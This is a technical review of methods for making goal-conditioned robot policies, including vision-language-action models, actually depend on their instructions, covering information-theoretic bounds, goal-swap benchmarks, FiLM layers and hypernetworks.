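# Techniques that strengthen a policy's causal dependence on its goal input

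## What it means for a policy to depend on its goal

A goal-conditioned policy is a rule for choosing actions. It takes a state s and a goal g and returns a distribution over actions, written π(a | s, g). The state is what the system observes, which for a robot is usually camera images and joint positions. The goal can be a target position, a picture of the desired outcome or, in most recent work, a sentence such as "pick up the red block". Because the goal is an input, an operator can give the same policy different goals at run time without retraining it.

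Trained policies often choose actions from the state and barely use the goal. Because the scene usually predicts the task, this defect stays hidden until someone asks for something unusual. Researchers have proposed remedies that change the training data, the training objective, how the goal enters the network, or how the policy runs after training. Judging these remedies requires a definition of dependence on a goal and tests that can detect it.

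### Policies that learn from demonstrations

Most goal-conditioned policies in robotics learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task, or a scripted expert does so in simulation, and the recording yields triplets of state, action and goal. Training minimizes the average of −log π(a | s, g) over those triplets, which is the starting objective in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The loss is low whenever the policy gives high probability to the demonstrator's action, whether it predicts that action from the image or from the instruction.

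A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy of this kind built on a pretrained vision-language model, which relates images to text. Developers add a component, often called the action expert, that outputs robot actions, and then fine-tune the whole model on demonstrations. This report refers repeatedly to three VLAs: OpenVLA-OFT, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. World-action models, a newer family, also learn to predict how the scene will change.

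Many of these policies use diffusion or flow matching to generate an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, from a chunk of random noise a₀. In flow matching, training mixes the noise with the demonstrated chunk a₁ in varying proportions, a_t = (1 − t)a₀ + t·a₁, and the network learns to predict the direction a₁ − a₀ from the mixture, the state and the goal. At run time, the policy turns noise into an action chunk by following the predicted direction for a few steps (ten for π0.5 and four for GR00T N1.7 in one recent set-up), with the goal as an input at each step. OpenVLA-OFT predicts the chunk directly, without starting from noise.

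A policy that has learned its usual goal from the training data performs well as long as the stated goal matches it. If an operator sets a different goal, the policy still competently pursues the old one. In *DeRail* (2026), a study of robots whose instructions change during a task, a policy fine-tuned on the instruction "remain still" often failed to stop when given that instruction mid-task. If the gripper was already close to an object, the policy tended to go on and grasp it. This matters for alignment because "stop" is the goal an operator most needs to be able to set, although a tabletop arm is very different from the systems that most alignment work is concerned with.

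### Changing the goal and nothing else

Suppose a table holds a red block and a blue block, and the instruction is to reach for the red one in 95% of the training episodes in this scene. A policy that ignores the instruction and always reaches for red will succeed in 95% of episodes drawn from the same mix. A 95% success rate is therefore almost no evidence that the goal influenced the policy's actions.

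A policy causally depends on its goal g if replacing g with another feasible goal g′, while holding the state fixed, changes the action in the way that g′ requires. The policy's responsiveness is how reliably the action changes in this way. Records of ordinary operation cannot show whether a policy depends on its goal, because the goal and the scene vary together in them.

Two tests apply this definition. A goal swap keeps the scene the same but gives a different feasible goal at the start of the episode, such as an instruction that specifies blue for the same table. A mid-episode switch changes the goal after the policy has started acting on another. *DeRail* formalizes this switch by giving the robot a source instruction until step t_s and a target instruction from then on, and it counts only completion of the target task as success. The experimenter also has to discard the rest of the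 current action chunk at the switch. Otherwise the robot keeps executing motions planned for the old goal, and this scheduling artifact makes it look as if the policy ignores the new one.

A robot may also fail any of these tests because it lacks the skill for the new task. It helps to record both the success rate, which is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task, and the grounding rate, which is the share in which it touches the object named in the instruction. A robot that is told to move the blue block but drops it has still followed its goal, so the trial counts toward the grounding rate even though the robot didn't complete the task.

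Three properties are easy to run together here:

- **The goal is encoded** if someone can recover it from the network's internal activations.
- **The action is sensitive to the goal** if changing the goal changes the action somehow.
- **The behavior obeys the goal** if the change is the right one.

To obey when its goal is swapped, a policy's actions must be sensitive to the goal, which requires the policy to encode the goal somewhere. But a policy can encode the goal without being sensitive to it, and can be sensitive to it without obeying. For example, a policy that reaches for blue when told to reach for red, and for red when told to reach for blue, encodes the goal and is highly sensitive to it but never obeys. More ordinary policies respond to an unfamiliar instruction by hesitating or fumbling on the way to the usual object, so they too are sensitive without obeying.

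### How much the training data rewards using the goal

Information theory makes precise why imitation can leave the goal unused. Let S, A and G be the state, action and goal as they occur in the training data. The conditional mutual information I(A; G | S) is the number of bits that the action carries about the goal to someone who already knows the state. It has two equivalent forms:

I(A; G | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, G) = H(G | S) − H(G | S, A)

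H(G | S) is a conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the goal that remains for someone who has seen the state. The entropy of a set of distinct goals is never negative, so the second form gives a bound:

I(A; G | S) ≤ H(G | S)

Xu and colleagues derive this bound for VLAs, and Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) use it in *LangForce*. In the first form, H(A | S, G) is the lowest loss any goal-conditioned policy can reach on the data, and H(A | S) is the lowest loss for a goal-free policy, π(a | s), which sees only the state. The difference between them is the mutual information. Discarding the goal therefore raises the lowest achievable training loss by at most H(G | S), however different the tasks are from one another.

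In the two-block scene the arithmetic is short:

H(G | S) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

It would be 1 bit if episodes were split evenly between red and blue. If the goal were red in every episode, it would be zero, and the training loss would be the same for a policy that follows instructions and one that always reaches for red.

The same quantity can be read off one action at a time, through the log-ratio

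log π(a | s, g) − log π(a | s)

which measures how much more likely the goal makes an action than the state alone does. Take a policy that always obeys. Averaged over the goals in the training data, it reaches for red 95% of the time and for blue 5% of the time, and that average is the goal-free policy. When the instruction asks for red, the log-ratio of reaching for red is log₂(1/0.95), about 0.07 bits. When it asks for blue, the log-ratio of reaching for blue is log₂(1/0.05), about 4.3 bits. Weighted by how often each request occurs, the two average to 0.29 bits, which is I(A; G | S) again. For a policy that ignores its goal the log-ratio is zero everywhere. The requests for blue, one episode in twenty, supply about 0.22 of the 0.29 bits, or three quarters of the reward for using the instruction.

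By Bayes' rule, the log-ratio also equals log p(g | s, a) − log p(g | s), which measures how much better an observer could guess the instruction from the scene and the action than from the scene alone. Several later techniques target this quantity or a related one. LangForce trains a policy to increase the log-ratio, and Counterfactual Action Guidance amplifies the corresponding difference between predicted actions at run time.

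The bound limits only how much the loss in that scene can reward following the instruction. A policy that learned to follow color words at other tables might still follow them at this one. Lian and colleagues write that a vanishing H(G | S) theoretically prevents a model from learning any dependence of action on instruction beyond what vision already captures, which seems too strong. Moreover, at a 95–5 split, the policy with the lowest loss still follows the instruction, so something other than the loss has to favor the shortcut for a model to learn it. Xu and colleagues propose that a policy that ignores language is a simpler function to learn. That is plausible, though the derivation itself does not show it.

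*ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes the mutual information I(A; G | S), estimated from the policy's own actions, as an easily computed proxy for how well a policy responds to new instructions, and reports a strong correlation between the two. This test is limited because it measures how much the actions depend on the goal, not whether they carry it out. The policy that swaps red and blue would score 1 bit on an even mix of goals, the same as a perfectly obedient one. The score also depends on the mix of goals, since the obedient policy scores 0.29 bits on the training mix and 1 bit on an even one.

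So far the example has treated the state as a single picture taken at the start, but an episode contains many states that all share one instruction. Before the arm moves, the uncertainty about the goal given the scene, H(G | S), is 0.29 bits. Once the gripper is halfway to the red block, H(G | S) is close to zero, because almost every training episode that passed through that state had the red block as its goal. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that in standard datasets, where people collect demonstrations for each task separately, language is informative for only a small fraction of the execution. On this account, a mid-episode switch should be harder than a goal swap, because it changes the goal in the states where the training data did least to make the policy depend on it.

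### What happens without an instruction

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with a single robot arm. Its four common suites contain ten tasks each. LIBERO-Spatial varies where objects are placed, LIBERO-Object varies which object the robot should pick up, LIBERO-Long has tasks with several steps, and LIBERO-Goal keeps the scene fixed while the task changes. In the first three suites each scene corresponds to one task, so a policy can identify the task from the image alone, whereas in LIBERO-Goal it needs the instruction.

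In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took the official LIBERO versions of three VLAs and removed the instruction at test time. Lian and colleagues went further and trained a VLA that never saw an instruction. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | given | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
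| OpenVLA-OFT | removed at test time | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0.5 | given | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5 | removed at test time | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π0 | given | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0 | removed at test time | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3VL-4B-GR00T | given | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3VL-4B-GR00T | absent from training | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 |

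Without language input, OpenVLA-OFT still averages 69.1% and π0.5 averages 51.7%. The LIBERO-Goal column shows where that performance comes from. LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks in one scene, so a policy that performs the same task regardless of the request succeeds about 10% of the time, which is almost exactly what three of the four policies score.

π0, the predecessor of π0.5, drops to an average of 18.5%. It would be a mistake to credit it with obedience on that account, because an empty instruction is itself an unfamiliar input and may simply break the policy. The goal swap bears this out.

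### What happens when the goal changes

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of goal swaps, by writing new feasible instructions for existing LIBERO layouts. CF-Spatial has 15 tasks that target objects that were only background in training, CF-Object has 10 that name a different object, CF-Long has 10 with several steps and new targets, and CF-OOD has 15 with objects absent from fine-tuning. Each task gets 50 trials. They score grounding and success both for the instructed task ("faithful") and for the task paired with that scene in training ("biased"). The two figures can add up to more than 100% because a robot may touch both objects.

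OpenVLA-OFT touched the newly instructed object in 4.7% of trials and the old one in 83.6%. π0.5 touched them in 30.8% and 65.6% of trials, and π0 in 28.8% and 63.0%. π0 depended far more than π0.5 on having some instruction present, but it followed a new one no better. Success rates were lower still, at 13.2% for π0.5 and 0.4% for OpenVLA-OFT.

Part of that shortfall is lack of skill, and a variant of the test helps estimate how much. The experimenters removed the training-task object from the CF-Spatial scenes and kept the new instructions. Averaged over the three policies, grounding rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and success doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%. In many of the earlier failures, then, the robot could have followed the instruction but went to the familiar object because it was there. The failures that remain without that object have other causes, and making the policy depend more on its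 goal won't necessarily fix them.

*RoboSemanticBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates skill from choice differently. Each instruction asks a multiple-choice question, and the robot has to pick up the block with the right answer. The motion is always the same, and the score, corrected for how often the robot grasps any block, is 0 for random choice and 1 for perfect choice. Eight of the nine VLAs averaged between −0.19 and 0.03, and the ninth, π0.5, averaged 0.05. The questions include arithmetic and school-level word problems, so the robot may pick the wrong block because it got the answer wrong or because the instruction didn't affect its action, which makes this a less clean test than object swaps.

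The most thorough of these is *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. It replaced the object named in LIBERO-Object instructions, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", with another object in the same scene. Every replacement was visible, reachable and present in the training set, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the results. The policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, π0.5 chose the original object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%. The 13.0% figure is for π0.5, and the corresponding grounding rate on CF-Object, which a different laboratory measured with a slightly different criterion, is 11.4%.

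In the same study, π0.5 still completed the original task 96.6% of the time when the nouns in LIBERO-Object instructions were replaced with random ones such as "volcano" and "umbrella". Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence cut success to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object and 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal. The experimenters also decoded the action prediction at each layer of the network and compared it with the prediction under the original instruction. Random sentences generally changed the prediction most, the name of another object in the scene changed it less, and nouns for absent objects changed it least. This comparison rests on one successful run per model, but together with the success rates it shows that the models don't ignore language completely, even though changing the instruction usually fails to change the target.

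To test encoding, Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a label off a network's activations. In π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the two policies they probed, the probes recovered the newly named object with essentially perfect accuracy both before and after fine-tuning. This was an easy task, because the probes read activations at the positions of the instruction's own words, one of which is the object's name. Still, the result shows that fine-tuning had not erased the goal from the network. They also found that fine-tuning reorganized these activations, so that they varied more with the scene and less with the named object. They note that none of this identifies the cause of the failure.

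Mid-episode switches give similarly poor results. Chen and colleagues interrupted policies at sampled points in LIBERO-Goal tasks, prompted them with every task in the set and ran each combination ten times. Without interruption, OpenVLA-OFT, MolmoACT (another open VLA) and π0.5 all complete more than 90% of these tasks. After a switch, their average success rates were 25%, 30% and 40%, respectively. The timing of the switch matters a great deal. *DeRail* also tested switching on tasks built from LIBERO-Goal, and π0.5 succeeded in 90.0% of trials when the instruction changed at step 10 but in 34.4% when it changed at step 25.

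Late switches are hard to interpret, though. A gripper hovering over the bowl may be in a position from which no demonstration continued to the stove, so the policy could fail to get there even if it responds to the new instruction. Comparing the actions a policy predicts from one frozen observation under several instructions avoids this problem, because the policy doesn't have to complete a task. *DeRail* made this comparison with four tasks and found that the predicted actions nearly coincided in some states but pointed in clearly different directions in many others.

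## Conditioning through FiLM layers and hypernetworks

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuned VLAs encoded the new object's name in their activations but still reached for the old object. One possible remedy is to change where the goal enters the network, so that it alters how the network processes the image. FiLM layers rescale visual features according to the goal. Hypernetworks go further and generate the policy's weights from the goal.

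### Why a network can discount a concatenated goal

The simplest goal-conditioned policy appends the goal vector g to the state vector s and passes both to an ordinary network. Its first layer computes

h = σ(W_s s + W_g g + b)

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function and training sets the matrices W_s and W_g and the vector b. If W_g ends up close to zero, the goal is gone after one layer and the policy is effectively goal-free.

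A large W_g doesn't settle the matter either. Changing the goal from g to g′ adds W_g(g′ − g) inside σ, and that vector is the same in every state. Obeying an instruction usually takes a change that depends on the state. Suppose g is 0 for "red" and 1 for "blue", and the blocks lie at positions x_red and x_blue. The gripper should head for

(1 − g)·x_red + g·x_blue

which multiplies the goal by parts of the state. A network with enough hidden units can approximate these products, but training has to discover how, and a rule that uses x_red alone is much easier to find.

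VLAs concatenate in a looser sense. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) describes how OpenVLA puts the embeddings of image patches and of the instruction's words into one sequence, which a language model processes with attention. Attention already multiplies functions of its inputs, so such a model can represent the products above. But each camera contributes 256 patch embeddings and a short instruction perhaps a dozen word embeddings, and nothing prevents the model from learning attention weights that leave the words with almost no influence.

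### Scaling and shifting features

FiLM stands for feature-wise linear modulation. A FiLM layer takes a vector of features F from somewhere inside the network and returns

F′ = (1 + γ(g)) ⊙ F + β(g)

where ⊙ multiplies element by element, and γ(g) and β(g) are vectors that a small learned function computes from the goal. When both are zero, the features pass through unchanged. A value of −1 in γ switches a feature off.

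In the example of the table with two blocks, a red feature has the value 0.8 at the red block, a blue feature has the value 0.8 at the blue block, and both are 0 elsewhere. A later layer adds the two features at each location and steers the gripper toward the location with the largest sum. Without FiLM, the blocks tie at 0.8. If the goal "blue" produces γ = −0.75 for the red feature and γ = +0.5 for the blue one, with β = 0, the red block's sum falls to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 and the blue block's rises to 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The gripper then goes to the blue block wherever it is.

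The multiplication matters here because a shift would raise the blue feature by the same amount at every location. A shift of β = 0.4 would also bring the feature to 1.2 at the blue block, but it would raise the red block's sum to 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, and the blocks would tie again.

Kim and colleagues added FiLM to OpenVLA-OFT and called the result OpenVLA-OFT+. They average the embeddings of the words in the instruction. Each block of OpenVLA's two vision transformers, which turn an image into patch embeddings, has its own projection from this average to γ and β. The modulation is applied between the block's attention layer and its feedforward layer. Both γ and β start near zero, so fine-tuning begins with the pretrained visual features almost intact.

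A vision transformer represents an image as a grid of patches, each with its own embedding of many hidden units, so a designer has to decide what counts as a "feature". Kim and colleagues report that modulating each patch embedding separately led to poor language following, but giving each hidden unit one scale and one shift, applied at every patch, worked. They don't give numbers for this comparison, and they justify the choice by analogy with FiLM in convolutional networks, which scales whole feature maps. The two-block example suggests a more specific reason. The function that computes γ takes only the instruction as input, so it can learn to amplify a unit that responds to blue when the instruction contains "blue", but it can't determine which patch contains the blue block.

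Averaging the word embeddings also discards word order, because these are the language model's input embeddings, which it has not yet combined. "Put the red block on the blue one" and "put the blue block on the red one" therefore produce the same γ and β. The language model still receives the words in order, so the policy could distinguish the two instructions, but not through the FiLM pathway.

### From two vectors to all the weights

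A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Here it maps the goal to weights θ(g), and a second network with those weights maps the state to an action. The second network never receives the goal as an input, so it can't learn to ignore it, but the hypernetwork can still learn to output nearly the same weights for every goal.

FiLM is a restricted version of the same idea. Placed after a layer Ws + b, it gives

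(1 + γ(g)) ⊙ (Ws + b) + β(g)

which is the same as replacing the weight matrix W with diag(1 + γ(g))W and adjusting the bias. The goal sets how strongly each feature registers, while W still decides what each feature responds to.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is another restricted version. Engineers mostly use it to fine-tune large models with less compute, by adding a small correction to each weight matrix. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) make the correction depend on a conditioning input. All conditions share two learned matrices, U and V, and a hypernetwork generates only the strength of each of the correction's n_r directions, where n_r is the rank.

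For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Weight matrix under goal g | Numbers generated per goal |
|---|---|---|
| FiLM | diag(1 + γ(g)) W | 512 (256 scales, 256 shifts) |
| LoRA, rank 64 | W + U diag(r(g)) Vᵀ | 64 |
| Full hypernetwork | W(g), unrestricted | 65,536, plus 256 biases |

For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, a single linear layer that generates FiLM's scales and shifts from a ten-dimensional goal embedding needs 5,120 weights, while one that generates the full weight matrix needs 655,360. FiLM can still add many parameters in larger models. In OpenVLA-OFT+, the projections from a high-dimensional language embedding into every block of two vision transformers make up 456 million of the 853 million trainable parameters.

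*Hypernetworks in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case of a full hypernetwork's extra freedom, in which training it is equivalent to training a separate policy for each task. This happens when the hypernetwork is a single matrix without a bias and its input is a one-hot code, with a 1 in the position of the current task and 0 elsewhere, so that each task selects its own column of the matrix. Such a system can't confuse one trained goal with another, but it is useless for a new goal because the corresponding column has never been trained. To work for new goals, a hypernetwork needs a goal embedding in which related goals lie near each other, and weights that vary smoothly with that embedding.

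### FiLM on a two-armed robot

The best evidence that FiLM can make a policy follow instructions comes from Kim and colleagues' experiments with ALOHA, a robot with two arms and three cameras. Two of their tasks depend on language. In one, the robot scoops a named ingredient (raisins, pretzels, or almonds with green M&Ms) into a bowl. In the other, it opens a pot, puts in a named item (a green pepper, a red pepper, or yellow corn), and closes the lid. Training used 15 demonstrations per ingredient for the first task and 100 per item for the second.

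The evaluation amounts to a goal swap. The experimenters arranged the table, ran the policy, restored the arrangement and ran it again with the next instruction, until they had covered all three. There were 12 trials of scooping and 24 with the pot, half of the latter with unfamiliar bowls on the table as distractors. Their scoring rubric has a separate entry for approaching the correct target. Converted to percentages, the scores are:

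| Policy | FiLM on image features | Scoop: approached named target | Pot: approached named target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | no | 33 | 33 |
| OpenVLA-OFT+ | yes | 100 | 79 |
| π0 | no | 100 | 54 |
| RDT-1B | no | 75 | 58 |
| Diffusion Policy | no | 92 | 38 |
| ACT | yes | 92 | 33 |

A policy choosing at random among the three targets would score 33%, so OpenVLA-OFT without FiLM was not following the instruction at all in either task. With FiLM, it followed the instruction every time in one task and about four times in five in the other. Kim and colleagues conclude that FiLM is essential for getting the model to attend to language, which seems right for this model on this robot.

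The other rows make it hard to generalize. π0 had no FiLM layers and still approached the named ingredient in every scooping trial. ACT, a small policy trained from scratch, had FiLM in its image encoder but performed at chance in the pot task. So FiLM was neither necessary nor sufficient for following instructions. These policies also differ in size, pretraining and much else, so the table can't be used to rank ways of feeding in the instruction. Only the comparison between the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT comes close to isolating FiLM, but the FiLM version has more than twice as many trainable parameters.

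FiLM improved the choice of target more than it improved completion. In the pot task, by the rubric's scoring, OpenVLA-OFT+ put the correct item into the pot in 29% of trials, compared with 17% without FiLM. In half of all trials, the robot went for the right item but failed to get it into the pot. With FiLM, the robot earned full marks for folding shorts and shirts, so the layers did not interfere with skills that needed no instruction.

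The entropy bound doesn't predict the failure without FiLM. When the same arrangement can go with any of three equally common instructions, the state leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the goal, so a policy that ignores the instruction has a higher training loss than one that uses it. Kim and colleagues offer two reasons why OpenVLA-OFT might have ignored it anyway. The instruction matters only at particular moments, such as when the robot has grasped the spoon and has to choose a container. And with several cameras, including one on each wrist, the images contain many incidental details that correlate with the right action.

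Their second reason points to a limitation in the entropy calculation, which treats a state as something that recurs, like "a table with a red block and a blue block". Camera images practically never recur. In a training set of 45 recordings, each image belongs to one recording and each recording has one instruction, so a network that can tell the recordings apart by a shadow or the exact position of the spoon can infer the goal from the image. For that network, H(G | S) on the training set is zero, and the loss doesn't penalize it for ignoring the instruction. The memorized details don't help on a new arrangement, so the policy falls to chance. This account would explain why the architecture mattered so much. The network could fit the training data either by memorizing the recordings or by following the instructions, and FiLM made following the instructions easier to learn.

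It would also fit with a footnote in which Kim and colleagues say they collected the 300 pot demonstrations when their policies followed language poorly, hoping that more data would help. They turned to other techniques only after the extra data didn't help enough.

### Where FiLM made little difference

FiLM barely changed average success on LIBERO. Kim and colleagues trained one policy on all four suites without FiLM and another with it, and these averaged 96.8% and 97.0% success on the standard tasks. With FiLM, success rose from 96.1% to 98.2% on LIBERO-Goal, the suite where the instruction is indispensable, and fell from 95.3% to 93.8% on LIBERO-Long. They also fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT without FiLM on BridgeData V2, a set of about 50,000 real demonstrations with a single-arm robot. The policy scored 90 and 75 out of 100 on two tasks that required choosing the named object from two. They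 suggest that FiLM was unnecessary there because the base model had already seen the Bridge data in pretraining and could follow language in those scenes.

Their explanation for LIBERO is that the policies without FiLM "already demonstrate good language grounding". When Fang and colleagues swapped goals on LIBERO-CF, OpenVLA-OFT rarely touched the newly named object, which contradicts this explanation.

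The policy that failed on LIBERO-CF almost certainly didn't have FiLM, so those results are not evidence against it. Fang and colleagues used the official LIBERO version of OpenVLA-OFT, and the success rates they list for it with its normal instructions match, suite by suite, those Kim and colleagues published for policies trained on one suite at a time, whose settings have FiLM turned off. Kim and colleagues also trained a FiLM policy on LIBERO, so the most important comparison here would be straightforward to make by running both versions on LIBERO-CF and seeing whether the one with FiLM reaches for the new object. Their own LIBERO test used only the original pairings of scene and instruction, where both versions already scored close to the maximum.

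### Hyper-GoalNet

*Hyper-GoalNet* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies a hypernetwork to robot policies whose goals are images. The paper argues that concatenation makes one fixed set of weights handle every combination of state and goal, whereas the goal should determine how the policy processes the state. The hypernetwork takes an image of the desired outcome and the current camera image, and generates the weights of a small three-layer policy, which takes the last two observations and outputs an action.

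The hypernetwork doesn't produce the weights in one go. It starts from an initial set and refines it through eight blocks, each of which computes

θᵏ = θᵏ⁻¹ + λᵏ·ψᵏ

where λᵏ and ψᵏ are outputs of learned modules that take the current weights and an embedding of the two images. The form imitates gradient descent, with λᵏ in the role of the step size and ψᵏ in the role of the gradient. In training, the goal image is a randomly chosen later frame of the same demonstration, and the loss is the squared error between the policy's action and the demonstrator's.

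Two further losses shape the space in which the encoder represents images. One trains a model to predict the next image's embedding from the current embedding and the action. The other penalizes every step of a demonstration on which the embedding moves away from the goal's:

max(0, d(z_{j+1}, z_g) − d(z_j, z_g))

Here z_j is the embedding of the image at step j, z_g is the embedding of the goal image and d is Euclidean distance.

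Zhou and colleagues tested Hyper-GoalNet on simulated tasks such as loading a coffee machine, threading a needle and assembling parts, with 950 demonstrations per task and 50 trials per condition. Averaged over the five shorter tasks, Hyper-GoalNet succeeded in 52% of trials. C-BeT, a transformer with fixed weights that also receives a goal image, succeeded in 32%. MimicPlay, which first plans a path for the gripper, succeeded in 12%. On two longer tasks, the success rates were 78% for Hyper-GoalNet, 59% for C-BeT and 35% for MimicPlay. The gap between Hyper-GoalNet and C-BeT was wider on a real arm, where Hyper-GoalNet completed 58 of 60 trials across four tasks and C-BeT completed 21.

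A plain policy that concatenates state and goal, goal-conditioned behavioral cloning, scored zero on every simulated task. That would be dramatic evidence against concatenation if concatenation were the cause, but Zhou and colleagues put the failure down to the baseline's training objective, which led it to overfit the demonstrations. C-BeT is the more informative comparison, and on the coffee task they also trained C-BeT with the same shaping of the image embeddings. The average success rates over three levels of difficulty were:

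| Policy | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| C-BeT | 55% | 69% |
| Hyper-GoalNet | 31% | 77% |

The hypernetwork did worse than the fixed-weight transformer without shaping and 8 points better with it. Much of its 22-point advantage in the main comparison therefore depends on the embedding space. The type of hypernetwork also mattered. When Zhou and colleagues substituted HyperZero, which outputs the weights directly without refining them, success on the same task was 16%.

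None of these experiments swapped the goal. Each test set up a task in a new random layout, supplied a picture of that task completed and counted completions. A policy that always loaded the coffee machine would pass the coffee test whatever picture it received. In their appendix, Zhou and colleagues also tested BeT, the predecessor of C-BeT, which takes no goal, and gave it an extra camera view and a longer history. Even without a goal, it averaged 45% on three of the test conditions, where Hyper-GoalNet averaged 67%. The experiments show that Hyper-GoalNet is a good way to learn these tasks, but its margin over its rivals could come from better control and have little to do with the goal.

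The design doesn't guarantee dependence on the goal either, because the hypernetwork also receives the current image and could generate suitable weights from that alone. A variant, Hyper-GoalNet(G), generates the weights only from the goal image. It did about as well, with 50% on the shorter tasks and 80% on the longer ones. It is also much faster, at 1.46 milliseconds per step compared with 6.33 for the full version and 13.61 for C-BeT, because it generates the weights once at the start of a trial. If the goal changed mid-episode, an operator would have to make the hypernetwork generate new weights. The full version does this at every step, so it would use a new goal image immediately.

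Zhou and colleagues warn that goals unlike those in training can lead the hypernetwork to generate erratic policies. This risk comes with making the policy depend strongly on its goal. If an unfamiliar goal produces a poor γ in a FiLM layer, the underlying weights W stay in place and the policy may keep some of its skill. If it leads a hypernetwork to generate poor weights, the policy may lose its ability to grasp anything, as well as its ability to choose the right object.

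### Starting a hypernetwork

Hypernetworks can also be hard to train. Standard weight initialization keeps a network's signals at a reasonable size from layer to layer. In a hypernetwork, it controls the size of the hypernetwork's own signals but not of the weights it generates, so the generated policy can start in a state from which it never learns.

Beck and colleagues measured how much this matters in meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent has to work out its current task from the states and rewards it has seen so far. An encoder summarizes this history in an embedding, and they compared ways of feeding the embedding to the policy. On a task in which a simulated cheetah must run forward or backward, a standard policy with the embedding as an extra input achieved an average return of 2,104, compared with 378 for a hypernetwork with the common Kaiming initialization.

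Their remedy, Bias-HyperInit, changes the initialization of the hypernetwork's last layer, which computes the policy's weights as φ = Wx + b from the hidden activations x. It sets W to zero and b to a good initialization for an ordinary policy. Every task then starts with the same working policy, and the policies differ between tasks only as W moves away from zero. With this change, the hypernetwork's return on the cheetah task rose to 2,300.

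They then compared the three ways of conditioning on Pick-Place, a simulated task in which a robot must move an object to a target location that varies. Over ten training runs, the standard policy had a success rate of 4.4%, compared with 34.2% for FiLM and 42.9% for the hypernetwork, both initialized with Bias-HyperInit. FiLM with a conventional initialization reached only 5.5%, so initialization mattered more than the choice between FiLM and a hypernetwork. The uncertainty on each of the two best results is about 16 points, too large to tell which method is better. The standard policy's score is suspiciously low, since the underlying method's developers had reported 29%, a result Beck and colleagues couldn't reproduce.

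Their result on ML10 bears more directly on new goals. ML10 has ten training tasks, such as opening a window, and five different test tasks. The standard policy and the hypernetwork with Bias-HyperInit had similar success rates on the training tasks (33.8% and 32.0%), but on the new tasks the standard policy succeeded in 10.2% of trials and the hypernetwork in 23.9%. With three training runs each, this is modest evidence that generated weights carry over better to tasks outside the training set. However, the agent in these experiments isn't told its goal and must infer the task from rewards. Because the tasks reward different behavior, an agent that ignored its own inference would do badly in training. By contrast, the robot policies that ignore instructions were trained on data that seldom penalized them for it.

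### A condition that changes in flight

Marquis and Farhood's experiment comes closest to a mid-episode switch. They trained controllers for a small simulated aircraft to follow a path while a control surface, either the rudder or an aileron, might be stuck. Six numbers described which surface was stuck and at what angle. One controller received these numbers as extra inputs. In the others, a small hypernetwork used them to modulate the hidden layers through FiLM or LoRA. All had the same main network, with two hidden layers of 64 units.

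In training, a surface was stuck from the start or became stuck partway through the flight, and then stayed at the same angle. The experimenters tested the controllers on such static failures and also on a "flutter" that had never occurred in training, in which the angle jumped to a new value every 0.2 to 1.0 seconds for up to ten seconds. These are the results for the rudder, the most difficult of the three surfaces, with peak distance from the path in meters:

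| Controller | Static failure, average peak | Flutter, average peak | Flutter, worst trial | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra inputs | 11.6 | 79.4 | 159.9 | 13,897 |
| FiLM | 9.6 | 18.7 | 26.7 | 31,510 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 9.7 | 20.1 | 29.9 | 33,645 |

The three controllers performed nearly equally on failures like those in training and differed only when the condition kept changing. Testing only static failures would have made the conditioning method seem hardly to matter, much as standard success rates on LIBERO make it seem that policies use the instruction.

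FiLM and LoRA performed about equally in this comparison, but both results depend on choices that have little to do with the policy itself. Reinforcement learning also trains a critic, a second network that estimates how well the flight is going. The FiLM controller above uses FiLM in its critic as well. With an ordinary critic, its average peak error under flutter was 43.7 meters. For LoRA at rank 16, conditioning the critic increased the error instead, from 31.1 to 48.7 meters. LoRA's error also varied erratically with rank, falling from 60.7 meters at rank 8 to about 20 at ranks 32 and 64, but exceeding 150 at rank 48. The table shows the best policy for each architecture, so a single training run with any of these methods might do considerably worse. The modulated controllers also have more than twice as many parameters as the one with extra inputs.

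The aircraft's goal stays the same throughout the experiment, and a stuck rudder changes only which actions will achieve it. The experiment still isolates an ability that a goal-conditioned policy needs, which is to change its behavior promptly and correctly when one input changes and everything else continues as before. FiLM and LoRA produced this ability better than extra inputs did, after training in which a controller that ignored the input would have drifted off the path and lost reward.

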